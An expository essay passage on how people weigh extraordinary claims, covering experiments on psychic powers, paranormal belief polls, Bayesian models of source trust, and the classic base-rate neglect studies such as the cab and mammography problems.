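Griffiths (2004) found something very different in an experiment with 101 Stanford undergraduates, reported in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*. Some read that scientists had tested people who claimed to influence coin tosses with their minds, flipping a fair coin 100 times in front of each one. The others read that scientists had tested drugs meant to affect the sex of unborn rats, counting the males among 100 babies for each drug. Everyone saw the same eight results: 47, 51, 55, 59, 63, 70, 87 and 99 heads, or males, out of 100. For each story, one group rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was that the person had psychic powers or that the drug worked, and another group labelled each result "just a coincidence" or "compelling evidence".

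The likelihood ratio for each result is easy to work out. By chance, the probability of a given number of heads is the number of ways to arrange them among 100 tosses, divided by 2¹⁰⁰. If the person can influence the coin, Griffiths assumes that every rate of heads is equally probable beforehand, and then each of the 101 possible totals has a probability of 1/101. So

likelihood ratio = 2¹⁰⁰ / (101 × number of ways to get that many heads)

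This ratio is about 0.6 for 59 heads, which slightly favours chance. It rises to about 3.7 for 63 heads, 430 for 70, and 1.8 trillion for 87. The ratios are the same for rats.

The students needed a more lopsided result to call it evidence of psychic powers than to call it evidence that the drug worked, and 99 heads persuaded them about as much as 70 male rats. Griffiths assumed that the students judged the likelihood ratios correctly, and calculated the prior that would best account for each student's answers. In the labelling task, the median prior was 0.0004 for psychic powers, or 1 in 2,500, and 0.23 for the drug. In the rating task, the medians were 0.0011 and 0.20. With the priors from the labelling task, a result of 70 out of 100 makes psychic powers about 15% likely and an effect of the drug about 99% likely.

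*From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) builds a general account of coincidences around these experiments. It defines a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to what someone currently believes, though not necessarily by enough to overcome the alternative's low prior. For example, eight heads in a row while a friend concentrates on the coin is a coincidence, whereas eight male rats in a row after an injection is the start of a discovery. On this account, people who draw wild conclusions from coincidences are usually right about how striking the event was, but err through "overestimation of the plausibility of novel causal forces".

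Another of Griffiths's experiments supports the claim that people judge the strength of evidence well. In it, 93 students rated how big a coincidence it would be to meet groups of people with particular birthdays, such as four people who were all born on the same day. Their ratings followed the likelihood ratios closely. Even babies may have some of this sense. Sim and Xu (2013), in *Infants' Early Understanding of Coincidences*, showed eight-month-olds a box of balls in six colours. The babies looked for about 14 seconds when the same colour fell out four times in a row, and for about 10 seconds when four different colours did, although each exact sequence was equally improbable. The longer looking shows that the babies noticed something odd, but not that they weighed two explanations.

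The figure of 1 in 2,500 is much less exact than it looks. A student who calls 70 heads a coincidence and 87 heads evidence could have a prior anywhere from about 1 in 430 down to 1 in 1.8 trillion, because Griffiths tested no results between those two. Both of his medians for psychic powers fall in this gap.

The calculation also assumes that students judged the likelihood ratios correctly. In the rating task, their more extreme judgments were more cautious than the model predicted. If they underrated very strong evidence or suspected a trick, their real priors were higher than the calculation implies. On average, students found 87 heads about as convincing as 63 male rats, although 87 heads is hundreds of billions of times stronger as evidence. That would be very strange if they compared psychic powers only with luck. Some of them must have started with priors far below the median or, like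 Jaynes with Gloria Stewart's card guesses, suspected something other than luck or psychic powers. The only sensible answer for a student who thought the psychic was cheating was "just a coincidence".

Even so, the large contrast between the stories is hard to explain unless these students brought a low prior with them, since nobody had told them how common psychic powers are. The difference from Thompson and Radell's readers probably has several causes. Stanford undergraduates are not typical of the public, and influencing a coin may strike people as stranger than reading minds. Griffiths also asked directly whether a person had psychic powers, whereas Thompson and Radell asked whether people lost weight, which readers could answer without considering telepathy.

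### Which findings will hold up

Most surprising claims that people meet in the news are about ordinary human behaviour, and the public judges these fairly well. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short descriptions of well-known findings and asked them to guess which had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. Of the 27 findings, 14 had held up. Participants were right 59% of the time from the description alone, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

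One person's guess is weak evidence. If lay readers were equally good at recognizing findings that would hold up and findings that wouldn't, one reader's guess that a finding would hold up would have a likelihood ratio of 59 to 41, or about 1.4. Agreement among many readers was much stronger evidence. In *Preprint*, a post about the study on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, Hoogeveen and her colleagues rank the findings by how confident the group was. Nine of the ten that people trusted most had held up, and none of the four that they doubted most had. Opinion was split on the other 13, five of which had held up. The one trusted finding that failed, which sounds like common sense, was that people feel worse about their lives after comparing themselves with someone everybody respects.

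So lay people's priors about psychological claims are informative, but they lean towards belief. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, participants tended to expect findings to replicate, which lowered their accuracy. That fits the generous ratings that Thompson and Radell's readers gave both therapies.

Some of the 27 findings were surprising, but none was extraordinary in the sense used here, because none conflicted with a large body of experience as telepathy does. People have watched others behave all their lives, so a dubious claim about behaviour can strike them as wrong at once, but few have comparable experience to draw on when a claim conflicts with physics. This seems to fit Truzzi's remark that how strange a claim seems to the public can differ from how much it conflicts with science.

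### What people tell pollsters

Surveys reach far more people than experiments do, but their questions are cruder. In May 2025 Gallup asked Americans about eight paranormal phenomena, and Yi and Hogenboom-Jones report in *Paranormal Phenomena Met With Skepticism in U.S.* that fewer than half of respondents believed in any given one. Belief was highest for psychic or spiritual healing, at 48%, followed by ghosts at 39%. For the other six, including clairvoyance and astrology, it ranged from 24% to 29%, and roughly one person in five was unsure about each. Belief in telepathy was 29%, according to Religion Unplugged's *Don't Believe Boo* (2025). The same article notes that the healing question also covered the power of the human mind to heal the body, so some of the 48% may have had only the placebo effect in mind.

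Since 2001, belief in telepathy has fallen by seven points and belief in healing and clairvoyance by six each, while belief in the other phenomena has hardly changed. Belief is also concentrated in a minority of the public. Yi and Hogenboom-Jones sort people into 34% who believe in five of the eight phenomena on average and 66% who believe in one. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because asking about religion beforehand seems to change what people say about ghosts and talking to the dead.

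In Chapman University's *Paranormal Beliefs* survey from 2016, 19% of Americans accepted that people can move things with their minds, which is what Griffiths's psychics were supposed to do. The Stanford students demanded so much evidence that it would be surprising if a fifth of them had agreed.

Yes-or-no questions don't show how sure people are. In June 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 8,276 American adults whether they believed in ghosts. Voronoi's *Belief in Ghosts* (2026) reports that 21% answered "definitely", 23% "probably", 14% "not sure", 16% "probably not" and 26% "definitely not". Someone with a very low prior would most naturally choose "definitely not", so ghosts are extraordinary to perhaps a quarter of Americans. More than half gave one of the three middle answers, and a single good story could be enough to sway them. In YouGov's *Most Americans say they have experienced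 at least one paranormal event*, a poll from October 2025, 41% said that psychics exist, but only 6% said so of vampires and 6% of werewolves. So the public does treat some claims as extraordinary, but not the claim that psychics exist.

The higher priors may come from personal experience. In the same poll, 60% of people said they had had at least one of 13 paranormal experiences, such as sensing a presence or hearing the voice of someone who wasn't there, and 29% said they had a paranormal ability. Hume's argument against miracles began from uniform experience, and these people do not think their experience has been uniform. They may well be wrong about what they saw or heard. Of those who reported an experience, 33% thought it more likely to have a scientific explanation and 35% a supernatural one. But someone who honestly believes she has heard a ghost has a reason for her high prior,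 and people who have had no such experience cannot expect her to share their lower one.

Trust in science does not reliably lower these priors. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Americans who go to church and trust science are also more likely* (2026), American University researcher Ruiqian Li describes a survey of 1,812 adults. Li's team measured how far people agreed that science is the only way to understand the world and that they should interpret spiritual matters for themselves, without religious authorities. Among people who believed in God, 40% of those who agreed with this outlook leaned towards belief in things like ghosts and curses, compared with 19% of those who rejected it. The outlook made no difference among people who did not believe in God or never attended services. The measure mixes trust in science with distrust of churches, and the distrust may be what matters. Gallup similarly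 found that weekly churchgoers were the least open to the paranormal. It also found that college graduates were less open than other adults, 28% against 38%, but 28% is still a large share.

### Extraordinary to whom

A survey answer about whether a phenomenon exists cannot be used directly as the prior for a particular claim. Someone can be certain that telepathy exists and still think that the man on stage is a fraud, just as someone who knows that people win lotteries can doubt a neighbour who claims to have won. But the general belief sets an upper limit on the particular one. A person who gives telepathy a one-in-a-billion chance of existing cannot give any single case of it a higher probability, while a person who is undecided about telepathy can find a single case likely.

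According to Gallup, about half of American adults believe in telepathy or are unsure about it, so to them it is not an extraordinary claim, even if it is to a physicist. The other half say they don't believe in it, but it is much harder to tell how strongly they disbelieve. The sceptics in Thompson and Radell's experiment rated a telepathic diet at 34%, and Griffiths's students behaved as if the prior probability of psychic powers was about 1 in 2,500 in one task and 1 in 900 in the other. Even the lowest of these figures is hundreds of thousands of times higher than one in a billion.

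Suppose they all learn of evidence for telepathy with a likelihood ratio of 100 and update perfectly. Someone who began undecided is now 99% sure that telepathy is real. Someone who began at 1 in 2,500 now gives it about a 4% chance, and the physicist who began at 1 in a billion gives it 1 in 10 million.

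## How a surprising claim changes trust in its source

If an undecided person and a physicist hear the same friend describe an experience of telepathy, they will end up with different opinions of telepathy, and probably of the friend too. The undecided person has little reason to think less of her, while the physicist may conclude that she is gullible or joking.

Bayes' rule implies that trust in a speaker should raise belief in what she says, and that the improbability of what she says should lower trust in her. Reliable people mostly say true things, and improbable things are mostly untrue, so reliable people seldom say improbable things. An improbable claim is therefore more likely to have come from someone unreliable, even if the listener never finds out whether it was true. McGrew's lottery analysis had this consequence for a witness whose error rate the listener knows. Usually listeners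 don't know the error rate and must infer it partly from the claims themselves.

### Coin-flippers and systematic liars

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this in 2003. A speaker answers a yes-or-no question. If she is reliable, she tells the truth, and if she is unreliable, she flips a coin. Let *r* be the listener's probability that she is reliable and *p* the prior of the claim. She will assert the claim with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 if it is true, and with probability (1 − *r*)/2 if it is false. So

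likelihood ratio = (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)

trust after the claim = *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *r*)/2)

The numerator of the second fraction is the probability that the speaker is reliable and the claim is true, since a reliable speaker would assert the claim only if it were true. The denominator adds the probability that she is a coin-flipper and the coin led her to assert the claim. The listener's trust in her rises if he thought beforehand that the claim was more likely true than false, and falls if he thought the opposite. The table shows a listener who starts out 80% sure that the speaker is reliable, which gives her word a likelihood ratio of 9.

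| Belief in the claim before | Belief in the claim after | Trust in the speaker after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 7.4% |

In the last row, a single sentence raises the probability of the claim from 1% to 8.3% and lowers the listener's trust in the speaker to 7.4%. Weighing the same report again with this lower trust would be a mistake, because the ratio of 9 already allows for the chance that she is a coin-flipper. If the listener started again from 1% with a trust of 7.4%, he would count the claim's improbability twice and end up at only 1.2%.

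Trust falls this steeply partly because reliable speakers in the model never make mistakes. If they were right 95% of the time, trust in the last row would fall only to 32%.

The philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allow for speakers who are wrong more often than right. In their model, a speaker's probability of being right can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the listener spreads his belief over that range. If his average is 30%, the speaker's word has a likelihood ratio of 30 to 70, and a claim he thought 50% likely falls to 30% when she asserts it. In the extreme case, a traveller who hears from a systematic liar that the road goes left should turn right. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a speaker's word can't make a claim less likely, because the likelihood ratio never falls below 1, so the least reliable speaker simply gives the listener no information.

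In Olsson and Angere's model, suppose a listener starts by treating every degree of reliability as equally likely for a stranger. If she asserts something with a prior of 1%, his average estimate of how often she is right falls from 50% to 34%. If she then asserts something he had no opinion about, his belief in it also falls from 50% to 34%. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the listener might ignore her second claim, but he would never treat her assertion as evidence against it. Experiments can test for this difference.

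### Nurses, drug addicts and valium

Collins, Hahn, Olsson and a colleague (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested both models on short stories about people making claims. In Experiment 1a, 99 people, most of them from mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden, rated from 0 to 10 how convincing a claim was when no speaker was given. Some read that drinking plenty of fluids is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and others read that valium is. They then imagined hearing the claim from Michael, described to some as a clinical nurse specialist and to others as a drug addict, and rated it again. Each person did this for six topics, always with the same combination of an expected or unexpected claim and a reliable or unreliable speaker. The other speakers, listed in an earlier conference paper with the same title (Collins,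 Hahn and colleagues, 2015), included an oven salesperson on commission and a five-year-old with a toy weather station.

In Experiment 1b, 131 people read the same stories but rated the speaker's reliability, once before hearing the claim and once after. The researchers then repeated both experiments as 2a and 2b on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with 79 people in each. They dropped one topic, a claim about Range Rovers, because the "unexpected" version had not struck people as unexpected. These are the average changes on the ten-point scale:

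| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, after a reliable speaker made the claim | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief, after an unreliable speaker made the claim | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

Most of the changes are clear and go in the direction both models predict, but the last figure, −0.20, has a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.22, so the true effect could be zero. I think the claims themselves may explain this. People in Experiment 1a gave the unexpected claims an average of 2.96 out of 10 before hearing who had made them, while the Mechanical Turk workers in Experiment 2a gave them 4.31. Under either model, a claim rated near the middle of the scale should reduce trust in the speaker only slightly.

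The models make different predictions for the second row. If a drug addict answers at random, his word should leave belief unchanged, but it lowered belief in both experiments. Collins and colleagues therefore think that Olsson and Angere's model describes people better. This seems reasonable for a drug addict who recommends valium or a salesperson on commission, since both have an obvious interest in what they claim.

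Readers may instead have assumed a fairly credible author when they first rated the claim, even though the questionnaire gave no source. When they learned that the author was a drug addict, they would have stopped counting that assumed credibility as evidence and returned to their real prior, as Bovens and Hartmann's listener would. In Experiment 2a, though, an unreliable speaker lowered belief nearly as much as a reliable one raised it, so under this explanation readers would have had to assume a very credible author at first.

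Experiment 3 did not mention reliability. Its 416 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, were split into three groups. One imagined overhearing Michael tell someone that valium was one of the best remedies for a severe cough, another imagined him saying this about plenty to drink, and the third heard no earlier claim. Michael then told them that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes, and they rated only that claim. Its average rating was 0.64 points lower after the unexpected claim about valium than after the expected one about drinking, and 0.56 points lower than with no earlier claim. The expected claim raised the rating by only 0.09 points compared with no earlier claim.

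Of these three differences, only the 0.64 met the researchers' standard for a clear effect. So the experiment doesn't establish that anyone treated Michael's word as evidence against Fluentem, but it does show that people carry their doubts about a speaker over to the next claim without prompting. Their doubts arose because they had not expected the claim about valium, even though nobody had told them it was wrong.

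Collins and colleagues worry that in politics, if people trust a speaker less merely because she says something they find improbable, those with different priors will come to trust different speakers, and later evidence will drive them further apart. Presumably, someone who describes a haunting would likewise gain credibility with people who believe in ghosts and lose it with people who don't, which may affect whether each group believes her when she later recommends a medicine.

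The ratings measure how convincing something is rather than how probable it is, so they test the direction of the changes but not their size. None of the claims was nearly as improbable as telepathy.

### Hiding a false claim among true ones

A speaker can also exploit this link between claims. Historical accounts of deception often recommend mixing false statements with accurate ones, and *Dressing-up disinformation*, a preprint, tested this tactic in three online experiments with 817 people in total. People found an implausible claim more believable when the same speaker also made an accurate claim on the same topic. In the first experiment, the implausible claim's average accuracy rating on a six-point scale was about 2.7 alone, 3.4 alongside an accurate claim, and 2.6 alongside another implausible one.

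The accurate claim raised belief in the implausible one regardless of the message's length or the order of the claims. The effect persisted when people could earn money for judging accurately, but it disappeared when different people made the two claims. This suggests that the accurate claim worked by raising trust in the speaker. If it had worked by making the topic sound more credible, it should not have mattered who made each claim. The accurate claim also raised belief in the opposite of the implausible claim when the speaker asserted that instead, which fits the same explanation.

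In Olsson and Angere's model, a speaker can make a Bayesian listener more likely to believe a doubtful claim by first making true ones. Suppose again that the listener treats every degree of reliability as equally likely, and then hears the speaker make *n* claims that he knows to be true. Her next claim will have a likelihood ratio of *n* + 1. If that claim has a prior of 10%, a single true claim before it raises its probability to about 18%. A claim with a prior of 1 in 10,000 would need 9,998 true claims before it to reach even odds, so the tactic should work far better on listeners who already find the claim somewhat plausible. It should also work best on listeners who know little about the speaker, as the preprint found when it tested models of this kind. The preprint suggests giving listeners more independent information about how trustworthy the speaker is.

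A more suspicious Bayesian would reason that liars also say true things, because it helps them, and that anyone can state well-known facts. If a liar and an honest person are equally likely to mention such a fact, hearing it should not change his trust in the speaker.

In the experiments by Collins and colleagues, an odd first claim lowered the speaker's credibility, while a sensible one hardly raised it. In the preprint, a sensible claim did raise credibility, and an odd one lowered it almost no further. This may be because people judged a neutral claim in the Collins experiments and an implausible one in the preprint. A speaker who has already said one implausible thing has less credibility left to lose.

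### Counting heads

A listener who can't judge any single speaker can still look at how many people agree. Psychologists tested how people do this with an imaginary game show, in which juries of 8 to 98 people voted on whether a trivia statement was true. Participants saw how each jury had split, for example 12 votes for "true" and 17 for "false", and estimated how likely the statement was to be true.

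Participants' estimates came closest to a Bayesian model in which the listener moves from their prior towards the share of jurors who voted "true", and further if the jury is larger. If 60 of 100 jurors vote "true", the model's estimate is close to 60%. A rival model that multiplies the odds juror by juror, as Babbage did with his witnesses, fitted less well. It can turn a modest majority in a large jury into near certainty. The Bayesian model is more cautious because it treats the jurors' reliability as unknown, and a split vote suggests that they are not very reliable on that question.

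In the last of three experiments, participants first judged 18 statements, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and then learned how a jury had voted. The Bayesian model predicted their final answers much better than rules that used only the vote or only their first opinion. But it best described fewer than half of the individuals (43% or 48%, depending on the measure), and a combination of models predicted the answers better than any single model.

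The instructions stressed that the jurors had deliberated independently, which is seldom true of people who report the same miracle. None of the trivia, true or false, would have overturned a large body of experience. The results show that people can combine a prior with a vote fairly well when the question is ordinary and the votes are independent.

### A second account of where the message came from

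Besides doubting the speaker, a listener may doubt that the message came about the way it seems to have. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, give the example of a text message from a sibling's number asking for money. The recipient will probably send the money if the sibling often texts, but may suspect a scam if the sibling nearly always phones.

For someone who completely trusts the obvious account of the message, this difference should not matter. A sibling who rarely texts is less likely to send such a message whether or not she needs money. If both probabilities fall by the same factor, the likelihood ratio stays the same, and so does the posterior. Noor and Yang, who are economists, treat this indifference to how rare a message is as the mark of complete trust. They prove that a person who gives it up, but keeps the other main features of Bayesian updating,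 must behave as if she mixed the stated account with one fixed alternative:

probability of the message = *t* × (its probability on the stated account) + (1 − *t*) × (its probability on the second account)

Here *t* is her trust in the stated account. She works this out once assuming the claim is true and once assuming it is false, then applies Bayes' rule.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a sibling who rarely texts would send the message on a given day with probability 0.0008 if she needed money and 0.00001 if she didn't. The likelihood ratio is 80. If the recipient's prior is 10%, complete trust would raise it to 90%. But suppose she puts 5% on a second account, in which a scammer has taken over the number and sends such a message 1% of the time whatever the sibling's finances. Then

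if the sibling needs money: 0.95 × 0.0008 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00126

if she does not: 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00051

The ratio is now about 2.5, and the posterior is 22%. The recipient's trust in the ordinary account falls from 95% to 14%, because such a rare message is much more likely if it is a scam. If the sibling texted a hundred times as often in both cases, the ratio on the ordinary account would still be 80, but the same 5% suspicion would reduce it only to 53, and the posterior would be 85%.

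Better evidence of the same kind would hardly help the rare texter. If she *never* texted for money without needing it, the ratio on the ordinary account would be infinite, but the mixed ratio would still be only 2.52. The possibility of fraud limited the ratio for Gloria Stewart's card guesses in the same way, and here a 5% suspicion is enough to do it. For a claim with a prior of 1 in 10,000, a message with the rare texter's original probabilities would raise belief to about 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 126, and trust in the ordinary account would fall to 2%.

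Suspicion can sometimes strengthen a message. Noor and Yang note that an unusual text from a sibling who normally phones might suggest an emergency, which should make the recipient more inclined to believe the sibling needs money. They prove that rarer messages always pull a person back towards her prior only if the second account tells her nothing about the claim, as with the scammer. No single second account can make her overreact to every surprising message.

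This listener weighs both accounts. *Weighting Models*, which describes an experiment on this choice, notes that economists often assume instead that people adopt whichever account fits the data best. Someone who did that would decide that the text was a scam and learn nothing from it. People could also underreact to strong evidence without being suspicious of its source. According to *Over- and Underinference from Signals*, people who know which conclusion a piece of news supports, but not how strongly, may always update by a middling amount.

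### Do rare messages move people less?

Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Tashfeen Saeed of Cornell University. *Decomposing Belief Updating* (Saeed, 2026), which seems to be the registered plan for that experiment, describes 800 participants in four groups. They see balls drawn from one of two bags, chosen at random, that hold different proportions of coloured balls. Depending on the group, participants estimate the probability of drawing that sample from each bag, the probability that the sample came from each bag, or both. One group sees the correct probabilities of drawing the sample before answering.

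A task like this can vary how rare a sample is without changing how strongly it favors one bag over the other. Suppose one bag is 60% red and the other 40% red. The chance of drawing two reds in two draws is 36% from the first bag and 16% from the second, a ratio of 2.25. Six reds in ten draws have the same ratio, but the probabilities are 25% and 11%. Noor and Yang report that Saeed's participants updated less, on average, when the sample was less likely from both bags but the prior and the ratio stayed the same.

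Their model predicts this for someone whose second account is uninformative. But a participant who knows the exact contents of both bags has little reason to suspect anything, unless she doubts the experimenter or her own grasp of the task. Rarer samples also tend to be longer, and six reds out of ten look less lopsided than two out of two, so people who judge by how lopsided a sample looks would also update less.

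Noor and Yang also report an experiment by the economist Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust the account they had of how the signals arose. The figure includes anyone with even slight doubt, so it is better evidence that complete trust is rare than that distrust matters much.

Limited trust can also produce behaviour that looks like bias. Noor and Yang imagine a student who gets feedback from an adviser and suspects it is less accurate than the adviser claims. If the student is confident that her research is good, criticism is more likely to come from an inaccurate adviser than from an accurate one. Criticism therefore lowers her trust in the adviser and she discounts it, while praise does not have this effect. A student who is equally sure that her work is mediocre will discount praise. Even if both students have the same suspicion and update by Bayes'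 rule, each will on average grow more confident in what she already believed.

The opposite suspicion, that a source is *more* accurate than stated, leads on average to base-rate neglect. In the cab problem, the evidence comes from a witness who is right 80% of the time instead of a medical test, and the textbook answer is again 41%. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the witness is always right, perhaps because people who testify are usually sure of what they saw. She then treats the witness as 90% accurate, which makes the likelihood ratio 9 and the correct answer 61%. An experimenter who expects 41% would count her answer as an error.

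## The classic experiments on base-rate neglect

In the 1970s and early 1980s, psychologists and doctors used a handful of short puzzles, including the cab problem, to argue that people neglect base rates. In most of them, people read a base rate and some evidence about a single case, then estimate a probability.

### Engineers, lawyers and a man called Dick

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) reported the first controlled experiment on base-rate neglect. They told 171 paid volunteers, recruited through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon, that psychologists had tested 100 successful professionals and written a short description of each. They told 85 of the volunteers that the group consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other 86 that it consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. All the volunteers then read the same five descriptions,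 supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated how likely each person was to be an engineer. They were promised a bonus for estimates close to those of an expert panel. One description was of Jack, a careful and conservative father of four who ignored politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

Nobody can say exactly how likely Jack is to be an engineer, because that depends on how much more often such a description fits engineers than lawyers. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti, in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, conclude that the problem has no Bayesian solution. That is true of any single answer, but Kahneman and Tversky compared the two groups. Both groups read the same words, so the unknown likelihood ratio should be the same for both and cancels out:

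ratio of the two groups' posterior odds = (70/30) / (30/70) = 5.44

If the group with 30 engineers gave a description a 50% chance of being of an engineer, the group with 70 engineers should have given it about 84%. The groups' averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%. The gap was statistically significant, so the volunteers did not ignore the proportions altogether, but the higher proportion of engineers multiplied the odds by only about 1.2.

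The participants understood what the proportions meant. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about someone picked at random, with no description, the typical answers were correct, at 30% in one group and 70% in the other. Participants' answers went wrong once they had a description to read, even an uninformative one. One of the five descriptions was of Dick, a married man of 30 with no children, able and motivated, popular with his colleagues and likely to succeed. Kahneman and Tversky wrote it to reveal nothing about his profession, so its likelihood ratio was about 1 and the right answers were still 30% and 70%. The median answer in both groups was 50%.

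The volunteers may have had some excuse, because the researchers had made up Dick's description, and anyone who suspected this had less reason to think that the stated proportions applied to him. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), who used the same task in *Presentation and Content*, consider random drawing crucial to whether people see the task as revising a probability at all. Kahneman and Tversky also expected more extreme base rates to have some effect, even on people with a clear stereotype in mind. Proportions of 30% and 70% are far less extreme than the priors that make a claim extraordinary.

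### The cab and the witness

Kahneman and Tversky also devised the cab problem, which the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel studied at length. In the version in Bar-Hillel (1977), *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, 85% of a city's cabs belong to the Blue company and 15% to the Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. When the court tests the witness in similar light, he names each colour correctly about 80% of the time and mistakes it for the other about 20% of the time. The textbook answer to how likely it is that the cab was Green is 41%, calculated in the same way as for the medical test, using a base rate of 15%.

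Most of the roughly 1,500 people in Bar-Hillel's research were applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who were given her problems in their entrance exams, so they had good reason to try. Of the 52 who answered the cab problem, 36% said 80%, which was also the median answer. Only about 10% came close to the Bayesian answer of 41%.

Bar-Hillel and other researchers tested variations of the problem on about 350 more people. They put the witness before the base rate, swapped the colours, asked how likely it was that the witness had made a mistake, and replaced the numbers with words such as "most" and "rarely". The typical answer still matched the witness's accuracy, even when the witness was right only half the time. Like the description of Dick, such a witness's report gives no useful information, so people should have answered with the base rate.

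Because people might simply defer to an eyewitness, Bar-Hillel wrote a problem without one, about suicide among people aged 25 to 35. The suicide rate is three times as high among single people as among married people, but 80% of the age group is married. Participants estimated how many of 100 people who died by suicide were single. The prior odds are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 3, so the answer is about 43. More than two in five of the 37 participants said 75, which would be correct if the two groups were equally large. Only six answers fell between 30 and 50.

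### What doctors made of a positive test

Doctors have more occasion than most people to combine a base rate with a test result. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease, if you know nothing about their symptoms. The question did not give the probability that the test detects the disease when it is present. If it always does, testing 1,000 people will produce about one true positive and 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. If it sometimes misses, the answer is lower. Eleven of the 60 answered 2%, and 27 answered 95%.

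Other people did no better in one repeat of the experiment. Only 12% answered correctly, according to *So You Think You're a Bayesian?*, an online essay about such problems.

In 2014 Manrai and colleagues published a repeat of the 1978 experiment, using people at a Boston hospital. They included 24 senior doctors, 26 junior doctors and a handful of medical students, according to Sinai EM, an emergency medicine site. Greenspun (2015) quotes the results in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*. Of the 61 people who answered, 14 gave the correct 2%, and 27 said 95%, the same number of people as in 1978. The share of correct answers had risen from 18% to 23% in 36 years, which could easily be chance in samples of this size.

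The mammography problem comes from the physician David Eddy's *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982), which examined how doctors use mammograms, or breast X-rays, to decide whether to do a surgical biopsy of a breast lump. Later researchers moved the question to routine screening. In the version in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer. A woman who has it gets a positive mammogram 80% of the time, and a woman who does not have it gets one 9.6% of the time. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has about a 7.8% probability of having cancer. *Explaining computation of predictive values*, a trial of ways to teach this calculation, cites a finding that 95 of 100 physicians put the figure between 70% and 80%, about ten times too high.

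### Three explanations

Kahneman and Tversky thought that people judge probability by resemblance, which they called representativeness. Jack resembles the popular idea of an engineer, so people think he probably is one. The number of engineers in the group doesn't affect the resemblance, so people ignore it. Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, give the example of Steve, who seems more like a librarian than a farmer however many farmers there are. Resemblance also explains people's judgments about Dick, who is equally like an engineer and a lawyer.

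Their best evidence comes from another experiment in the 1973 paper, about a student called Tom W. A personality sketch described him as intelligent but uncreative, tidy, fond of corny puns and science fiction, and not much interested in other people. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A second group, of 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. A third group had estimated how many students were in each field, and the fields ranked as more likely for Tom tended to be those with fewer estimated students, with a correlation of −0.65. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in the humanities or education, although the third group had estimated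 that the humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science.

Kahneman and Tversky asked psychology graduate students to predict Tom's field of study from a personality sketch, without giving them base rates. The students surely knew that the humanities and education had more students than the fields that best matched the sketch. They also had little faith in the sketch, which was supposedly based on personality tests Tom took in high school, and estimated that predictions from such tests would be right 23% of the time. Even so, their predictions did not follow the base rates. When Kahneman and Tversky told other people almost nothing about a student named Don and asked them to predict his field, the answers did follow the base rates.

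If people judge by resemblance, they should also pay too little attention to how reliable the evidence is. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict ten students' grades from a single score for each student. They told some people that the score was the student's class rank in grades, and others that it came from a test of mental concentration whose results varied with mood and sleep. The second group should have kept its predictions closer to the average, because an unreliable test predicts grades less well, but its predictions were about as spread out as the first group's.

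Bar-Hillel argued that resemblance could not be the whole explanation, because a witness's report does not resemble a Green cab. She thought people ignore base rates because they feel it is right to. On her account, people rank information by how relevant it seems to the case and let the most relevant piece decide, combining two pieces only if they seem equally relevant. In the journal version (Bar-Hillel, 1980), she added that information seems more relevant when it relates more specifically to the case.

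She found some support for this. In one variant of the cab problem, a witness who was right 80% of the time said Green and another who was right 70% of the time said Blue. Of 27 people, 14 answered 55%, halfway between the 80% implied by the first witness and the 30% implied by the second. So people can combine two sources when both seem to be about the same cab, although they do it badly. When both witnesses said Green, 24 of 29 people answered 75%, halfway between 80% and 70%. Two independent witnesses who agree should be more convincing than either alone. On the usual assumptions, the correct answer is 62% with the base rate and 90% without it. Bar-Hillel also cites an experiment by Lyon and Slovic, who offered people arguments for using the base rate, the witness or both. Half chose the witness alone, although the correct argument was among those offered.

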